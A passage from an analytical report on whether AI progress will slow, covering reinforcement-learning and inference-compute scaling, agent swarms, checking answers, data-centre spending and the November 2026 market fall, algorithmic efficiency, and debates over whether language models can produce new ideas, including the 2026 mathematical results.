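Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. On mathematics, RL usually raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeds, training Qwen on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. They explain these results by saying that RL changes how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. The model can solve new problems when a strategy becomes more common, but it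 stops solving some old ones when a strategy almost disappears.

In 12.7% of its responses, the RL-trained Qwen used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

Giving the base model more attempts cannot fully settle whether RL adds new abilities. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would eventually produce even a brilliant proof. If RL raises a success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises from 9.5% to nearly 100%. Whether that counts as a new ability is mostly a matter of definition. It is more useful to ask how rare a success can be before RL no longer finds it.

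Reliability also matters more on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task in 0.5% of its attempts, and at 99% per step it completes 61%. Much of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete could therefore come from RL that makes them more reliable without adding new strategies. Those gains would end once the steps were nearly perfect, and further progress would then require a better base model or a new idea.

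### What longer reasoning costs

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more inference compute for each answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, found that letting a program compute for 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart on which the score rose steadily with the compute spent on thinking. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that the compute axis was logarithmic and had no absolute values. On such an axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the cost. Suppose that a model scores 20% when it spends $1 on each problem and gains 15 points for every tenfold increase:

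| Cost per problem | Score | Extra cost of the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | |
| $10 | 35% | $9 |
| $100 | 50% | $90 |
| $1,000 | 65% | $900 |
| $10,000 | 80% | $9,000 |

These points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which makes similar gains seem likely to continue. On a linear axis, the first four points fall within the left tenth of the chart, and the line from there to the last point is almost flat.

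Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from spending more compute on RL training and on inference. He estimates that RL training typically needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. *How well does RL scale*, the online version of the essay, extends the comparison to pretraining. Other researchers estimate that inference compute must increase 1,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, like those between GPT models. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would need a millionfold increase. Ord expects most future gains from reasoning models to require more thinking per answer, which makes each use more expensive.

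The exchange rate can't hold everywhere. It implies that a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL training could catch up by thinking 100 times as long, which is doubtful because models learn to use long reasoning well largely through RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that there is little data on how RL scales and that the cost of any given level of capability falls fast. The Obsolete Newsletter reported in November 2024 that inference had become almost 1,000 times cheaper in less than two years. At that rate, the $10,000 answer in the table would cost about $10 within two years.

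Falling prices make existing abilities cheap, but going further is still very expensive at any given moment. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord concludes that every kind of compute scaling still brings steady gains, but only for a limited time.

How an agent uses its budget also matters. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that if a model attempts a problem many times independently and keeps the best result, its Elo rating (the rating used in chess) grows only with the logarithm of the compute. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts can do better for a while, but then it slows down too. In one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. In chess, those leads would mean expected scores of about 82% and 88%.

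### Many agents at once

Developers now also run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model on the same problem. Naam argued in October 2026 that this increases speed much more than intelligence. He noted that some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that doubling the number of AI researchers at least doubles their output. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems at best grew by a constant amount with each doubling of the number of agents, and some levelled off.

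Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this well. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Ord's estimate for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents is somewhat more favourable. He assumes that n agents working together accomplish as much as n^λ perfectly coordinated agents, and puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for human teams. By this estimate, 10,000 agents accomplish as much as 100 to 630 perfectly coordinated ones. This doesn't contradict Naam, because Ord's figure describes how much faster a group finishes work it can do, while Naam is mainly asking whether a larger group can solve harder problems.

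The best-known result from a large group of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of them had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Brown, who works on OpenAI's multi-agent systems, gives less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents. He credits the underlying model and thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are so expensive.

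A month later the company released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, which Mowshowitz says in *AI #189* took an average of three hours of "Pro-level compute" each. Such low compute use also suggests that the model mattered more than the number of agents, although more agents may help with the problems that remain unsolved. Using many agents also saves time. The Navier–Stokes run used 880,000 agent-hours, which would have taken a single agent a century.

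Controlled comparisons provide better evidence against Naam's view. Understanding AI describes a study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams of agents scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time. On one task, only the team reached the end.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, then found a better way to organise 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten, with a program picking the best team's result, beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers ran one. An example with invented scores shows why this can work:

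- Lone agents average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100 typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 63.
- Teams of ten average 60 with the same spread. The best of ten teams typically scores 1.5 standard deviations above that, or 68.
- One team of 100 averages 63, and there is no second result to choose from.

Small teams of agents gain from cooperation as well as from luck, so Naam's curves partly reflect how researchers organised the agents, and better organisation can raise the curves. Wang and colleagues used no more than 100 agents, so their results don't show that the curves will stop flattening.

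Groups of agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with compute. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that 16 agents did best, because larger groups split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that groups combining different models did better than groups of identical ones. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, likewise expect deep breakthroughs to come from agents that think differently from one another.

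Copies of one model share its blind spots, so their attempts are not independent in the way the formula for k attempts assumes. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of half the problems in a test and no chance of solving the rest, its score levels off at 50% however many copies attempt the test.

Training may improve cooperation between AI agents. Brown says that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted them. OpenAI now trains some models together with other agents. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management researcher reports having expected that people would need to design the agents' organisation for some time, but the agents learned to do it themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that can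 itself improve, though no one knows how quickly.

### When no program can check the answer

A model that succeeds in 0.01% of its attempts is useful only if a checker can find the rare success. The checker has to be even more accurate than for synthetic data, because one that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 would pass about ten wrong answers for every right one. Taking the most common answer doesn't help, because the right one is so rare. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs almost never accept a false one, which is a large part of why repeated attempts and large groups of agents have worked so well in mathematics.

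The gains from using multiple agents also depend on having a way to check their work. Wang and colleagues' method requires a program that can score every attempt, and the Microsoft and Berkeley team found that groups helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. The gains are smaller where agents can rely only on one another's opinions. *PACE* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which models answered questions that required several steps of deduction. With 100 tokens for thinking, several models debating scored 7.7 percentage points higher than one model working alone, though the limit cut off the reasoning in both cases. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single model scored two to four points higher.

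Some training on checkable tasks carries over to other work, but the mixed results of Cheng and colleagues show that developers can't count on it. To judge a legal strategy or a research plan, they need human graders or another model. Running 10,000 agents on such a task mostly produces more proposals for someone to read.

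## Limits on money, chips and power

Diminishing returns in pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning stall AI progress only when developers can no longer multiply their inputs fast enough. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes diminishing returns as a growing need for time, electricity and hardware, which developers can meet only if chips and methods keep getting more efficient.

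Lu's equations can show what happens if a developer's yearly budget of chips and power stops growing. If efficiency never improved, ten years on a constant budget would cut the reducible loss by just under a third, using the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154. A third of that cut would come in the first year. If efficiency doubled every year, the same budget would cut the loss by two thirds over the same ten years.

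### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but spending has grown more slowly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, most of it on data centres and the chips inside them.

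If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, then with spending up 84%, the compute these companies buy would grow about 2.6-fold a year. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only if developers give them a rising share of the chips or run them for longer, and neither can go on indefinitely.

Spending growth may also slow in 2027 without any crisis. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars, 37% more than in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would be 59% more if it covers the same companies. On the same assumption about prices, the companies would buy 1.9 to 2.2 times as much compute as in 2026.

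Scaling also faces physical limits. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that electricity would be the first limit, capping training runs at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, limited by advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds it data. A developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP today and increases that fivefold each year would reach the electricity limit in a little under five years.

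Some shortages have already appeared. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Google has more demand for its data centres than it can meet, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) identifies higher borrowing costs and too little power for new data centres as the main limits on construction. It also describes how better methods can ease a shortage. When Google published a way to run models with far less memory, shares in memory makers fell, although one analyst expected cheaper AI to increase demand for memory in the long run.

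### How disappointed investors could slow AI

Companies have to pay for data centres years before they know how much customers will use them. A financial disappointment could therefore reach the models like this:

1. AI revenue grows more slowly than investors expected.
2. Lenders ask for higher interest, and shareholders object to further spending.
3. Companies order fewer chips and postpone new sites. Data centres that are nearly finished still open, so compute keeps growing for a while.
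4. Later training runs are smaller than planned, and researchers get fewer chips for experiments.
5. Models improve more slowly, which gives customers less reason to spend more.

The four biggest companies have less spare cash to absorb this than they had a year ago. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (what is left from their operations after investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the past year. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. The four and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America expects their cash flow to be about negative $163 billion in 2027.

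#### Whether AI is paying its way

According to Constantin, Stanford's AI100 panel wrote that AI is not yet paying its way, meaning that it has no visible effect on macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Investment in chips and data centres has already surpassed that of earlier booms.

Anthropic's accounts look much better than that. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose mainly because the company had become more valuable. Compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring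 revenues* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so investors have no comparable prospectus for it.

The panel and Anthropic can both be right, because a company that sells AI can prosper before its customers do. The customers' returns matter more in the long run. But Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago, which they would be unlikely to do if most of them saw no benefit.

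The harder problem is the size of the investment. Google writes off servers over six years and data centres over seven to 40, and about 65% of its latest technical investment went into servers and networking. If the same split holds for all four companies and their buildings last 20 years, the $730 billion they are spending in 2026 will add about $90 billion to their yearly costs, before electricity, staff and interest. By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. Cloud computing revenue also helps cover the costs. Google's more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, but some of that is money Anthropic pays Google for computing power, so the two companies' revenues partly overlap.

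Revenue therefore has to keep growing fast. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Growth has slowed, but 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic also has $131 billion in hand and could survive a bad year on the stock market. That money would not cover all its plans, since its agreements for chips and computing power over the coming decade are worth up to $807 billion, though some of these are conditional.

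### The market fall of November 2026

Investors started to lose confidence in October, and they grew more worried after the Democratic Party won the US midterm elections on 3 November, fearing that the new Congress would hold up data-centre construction. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in a day, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

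On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record. That day Anthropic, which had listed its shares the week before, traded 11% below its offer price, and an index of chip makers stood 43% below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 then recovered slightly and ended the month about 17% below its record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

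None of this is evidence that models have stopped improving. Inflation of 3.8%, new tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates would have hurt technology shares anyway. Lower share prices would slow AI progress only if companies built less as a result.

That is most likely at the "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, rose to almost 18%. A company that borrowed at that rate to buy chips that last six years would need to earn about 35% of their price in the first year just to cover interest and depreciation, compared with 23% at 6% interest. The big four have announced no comparable cuts, but they made their promises to spend more in 2027 in late October, before the worst of the fall. Their guidance in early 2027 will be a much better indication of whether they will cut spending.

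### Votes against data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Trackers that define such measures differently count up to 46. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the result as a wave of bans and construction halts, in which 77% of voters rejected data-centre development.

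Several of the measures apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts or last only for a set period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A 25-megawatt limit would still rule out the largest AI sites, which need a gigawatt or more, but their developers can often build elsewhere.

Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to bring online by 2027. Sites that still need permits are at greater risk. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk. If that year's additions were meant to expand total capacity by half, losing 30%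 of them would reduce the expansion to 35%. This would be a noticeable slowdown but not a stall, unless the opposition spread to whole states or stopped approved projects.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Developers could respond to a shortage of chips with better methods. At recent rates, physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows fifteenfold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years. If physical compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency kept growing threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same gain would take 5.4 years.

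That case is optimistic because it assumes methods would improve just as fast with fewer new chips. The table also includes a case in which slower growth in compute slows efficiency gains proportionally.

| | Physical compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years for a 3,375-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3 |
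| Compute slows, efficiency does not | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.4 |
| Both slow in proportion | 1.5-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.98-fold | 11.9 |

Whether a shortage of compute would be a nuisance or a stall therefore depends largely on where efficiency gains come from.

#### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. The economist Parker Whitfill later argued that the true total may be ten times smaller, or about 2 times a year, because the models with better methods also tended to be bigger.

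Most such estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, capability is a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

That paper's estimate of progress assumes that better methods raise b, which helps small and large training runs equally. The paper also discusses the possibility that they raise k, the slope of the line, which would help larger runs more.

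Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this second possibility. They took a small modern language model, put back older versions of its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older network design, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

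The team then compared designs at different scales. Today's language models use the transformer, which replaced the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team attributes 88% of the gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both changes save more as compute grows.

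When a design saves proportionally more compute at larger scales, methods can seem to improve even though nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 100 at 10²⁴. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would go from the first scale to the second in 5.7 years, and its measured efficiency would rise by about 50% a year over that period. This gain would stop if the developer's compute stopped growing.

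*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version. With training compute T and quality of algorithms A, let

capability = T × A while A is smaller than T, and T × T after that

If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this limit applies in the real world. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because compute was growing and they needed them. If compute stopped growing, they could look for other methods.

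The 88% figure should be treated with caution for two more reasons. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Chinchilla, so most of the result is extrapolation. The study's total also excludes gains from better training data, because estimates of those gains were too uncertain. Better data probably explains much of Llama 3's lead over the far larger Falcon, and that kind of progress does not need ever larger training runs. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that efficiency would keep tripling every year if compute stopped growing.

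#### Forecasts under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency grows only through experiments that need compute. In the long run

growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold. A drop from fivefold to 1.5-fold growth cuts the rate by about three quarters, as in the last row of the table, so a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every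 16.

In OpenAI's spending plans, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under the model, this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

The forecast's dates are already outdated, because it starts from a doubling time of seven months and progress has since been faster. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. The slowdown would then delay AI's ability to do longer tasks instead.

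The central assumption is also open to dispute. The paper's model treats compute as the only limit on research, which rules out AI systems speeding it up through better ideas alone. As a check, the paper compares AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law, as the paper's model requires, but levelled off somewhat for the largest AI models. The paper does not treat this result as decisive. In an appendix, it presents a version in which human researchers also contribute. Slower growth in the research workforce then slows progress too, by an amount that depends on how well compute can replace people.

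### Pauses that developers choose

Developers sometimes slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay can leave a gap in a chart of capability over time, but the gap isn't evidence of a technical limit.

A long pause could still limit funding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, and other industry leaders agreed. Chip shares fell worldwide, and the market strategist Steve Sosnick warned of "a rethink of AI spending", but the shares recovered within about a week. After November's losses, investors might be less patient with companies that have borrowed for data centres and then leave them partly idle.

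## Whether current learning methods can produce new ideas

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress will depend more on better methods. AI systems could invent those methods only if they can produce ideas that people have not already written down. Several prominent researchers have argued that language models cannot, because of the way they learn. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the boldest versions of this claim, but much weaker evidence about subjects where no program can check an answer.

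### What counts as a new idea

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both new and useful. A random string of letters is new but useless, and a copied proof is useful but not new. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden pointed out that an idea can be new to the person who has it without being new in history. She also described three ways in which people arrive at new ideas:

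- They combine familiar ideas that nobody had connected before.
- They explore what a known set of rules allows, as a chess player does who finds a new opening.
- They change the rules, so that people can think things that made no sense before. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two.

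By 2025, models could probably combine ideas. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual. Other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the result when The Decoder covered it in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

AI progress does not always require the ability to change the rules, which is mostly what people have in mind when they deny that models can be creative. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on attention, a mechanism that researchers had used in machine translation since 2014. The transformer's inventors kept attention and removed the older network around it. A system that could only combine ideas and explore within existing rules might therefore still find methods as valuable as the transformer.

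### Whether prediction favours typical ideas

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, tried to calculate a ceiling in *The Cat Sat on the …?* (2025). He treats the probability p that a model gives a word as a measure of how well the word fits and 1 − p as a measure of how new it is, and multiplies the two:

creativity = p × (1 − p)

After "the cat sat on the", the words "mat" and "spreadsheet" both score close to zero, because "mat" fits well but is not new and "spreadsheet" is new but does not fit. The highest possible score is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Cropley concludes that language models can reach roughly the level of a good amateur but not that of an expert.

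The ceiling exists only because he measures usefulness and novelty with the same number. Suppose a proof needs a step that the model gives a probability of 0.05, and a program confirms the step is correct. The step's usefulness is then 1 and its novelty is 0.95, so it scores 0.95. The model would need about 20 attempts to find it. A long text can also be new even if every word in it is predictable. If a model gives each of 1,000 words a probability of 0.99, the chance that it writes exactly that text is 0.004%.

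Cropley's argument is stronger when nothing outside the model selects the good answers, as in fiction. Mowshowitz considers AI systems still remarkably bad at writing. But he quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the first part of an obscure detective novel and found that they wrote better when asked to predict what came next than when asked to write. This is one person's informal test, but it suggests that some of the blandness of AI writing comes from post-training rather than from prediction itself.

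### Adapting to unfamiliar tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By this standard, a model that passes a law exam after reading thousands of similar questions may be less intelligent than a child who quickly learns an unfamiliar game.

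Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. The third version, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win by trial and error. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 63% in September.

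A rise from under 1% to 63% in less than six months is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to adapt. But it doesn't prove that the models meet Chollet's definition, because developers knew what kind of test it was and could train on similar games, which would make the hidden ones more familiar. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with the same weights but different software around it, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a game. At least for Astra, much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what it had already found out, and better software could handle that.

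### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, argues that text describes only a small part of reality. A child, for example, learns that unsupported objects fall by watching them fall. LeCun wrote in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions.

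He has also argued that models which write one token at a time must fail on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, the chance that every token is right is about one in 22,000. The formula assumes that the model never corrects an error. Suppose a program checks the work after every 100 tokens and the model rewrites any part that fails. Each part has a 90% chance of being right, so the model needs about 111 attempts to finish all 100 parts, which is 11% more work, and it almost certainly succeeds.

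If the formula applied, a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of being right, even at one uncorrected error per million lines. Claude helped to produce a correct proof of that length in 2026, so accumulating errors do not limit all long work. The objection still has some force where no one can check the parts.

LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and proving a theorem doesn't show whether a model understands what happens when someone tilts a full cup.

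Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that a language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it doesn't get better at a problem by working on it for a year, as a person does. He and David Silver argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own actions, because imitating people cannot take them far beyond what people know.

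Written records can replace some of this learning. The final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code in the original 17-million-line proof, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet added to the standard library of computer-checked mathematics. Later steps could use each tool without any change to Claude's weights.

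Some of what people learn from experience is harder to write down. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reported Tao's view that models lacked the intuition that warns a mathematician when an approach is going wrong. Tao noted that programs for chess and Go had developed something like it. One of them, AlphaZero, did so by playing against itself, the kind of learning that Sutton recommends. Developers of language models also train on their models' successes and failures, but usually between one model and the next. Sutton's objection may therefore point more to a delay in learning from experience than to a limit on what models can learn from it.

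### What experts think of AI research ideas

The best-designed comparison of human and AI research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024), which covers research on language models. In the study, 49 researchers and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on the same seven set topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide who had produced them, and 79 experts then rated them blind.

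The AI ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.8. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, though that difference could have been due to chance. The participants probably did not submit their best ideas, because most of them came up with one especially for the study.

The system also repeated itself. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were different enough to count as separate ideas. Generating another 4,000 would have added few new ones.

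For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a proposal written by either an expert or the AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the proposal and wrote a short paper, which other experts then reviewed. Scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, including on novelty. The AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas, and on several measures they scored lower.

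So the experts in the first study could not reliably tell from a proposal how good an idea was, and they overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones. If developers reward a model for proposals that experts like, they may get proposals that sound better without working better. These studies used a 2024 model, and today's models are far more capable. But METR's researchers rejected every evaluation design that newer models produced, which suggests that the problem remains.

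### Why models give similar answers

Different models also produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, and compared the answers of more than 70 models. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or a weaver. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical answers score 100%, answers from different models typically scored between 71% and 82%.

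In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four developers for hypotheses in two natural sciences. These hypotheses also resembled one another, both when the task was to interpret results and when it was open-ended.

The paper attributes much of the problem to post-training with human preferences. People who rate the answers tend to prefer what is familiar, so unusual answers become rarer. Earlier research by Robert Kirk and colleagues measured this loss of variety. Models may also pick up habits from other models when developers train them on those models' output. In an experiment that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model picked up another's bias after training only on sequences of numbers the other had produced.

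This sameness matters most when the right idea is unlikely. Suppose each of 1,000 independent researchers has a 0.2% chance of pursuing the hypothesis that turns out to be right. The chance that at least one does is 86%. If 1,000 copies all choose the same hypothesis, the chance is still 0.2%. Real copies vary somewhat, and a developer can tell them to pursue different approaches, but someone has to think of those approaches first.

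In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after making it. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the pattern as an error. Many of Shechtman's colleagues also dismissed it, but the discovery required only one scientist to take the pattern seriously. A population of near-identical models may not include any that would.

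The paper concludes that greater scale and better software around the models will not be enough. Its case against software is stronger than its case against scale. In one study it cites, the choice of base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success on scientific tasks, while the surrounding software accounted for 1.5%. But if the base model matters that much, a better one may well bring large improvements, and developers have been getting better base models through pretraining.

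A model has also gone against expert opinion in a prominent case. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle it, and their papers mostly gave the model reasons to believe it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

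### The mathematical results of 2026

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but it got groundbreaking answers only after it switched to its 0.76-loss model. This is some evidence that better pretraining improved the models' ability to find new arguments, although OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI says its agents solved in September, is whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's version allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming the stronger result that this can happen with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported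 within days that the two had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. Outsiders cannot fully check the proof until they do.

OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. Understanding AI counted 706, while The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts. The total is a poor measure of creativity because the results vary greatly in importance, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians as scrambling to assess which are correct and which matter.

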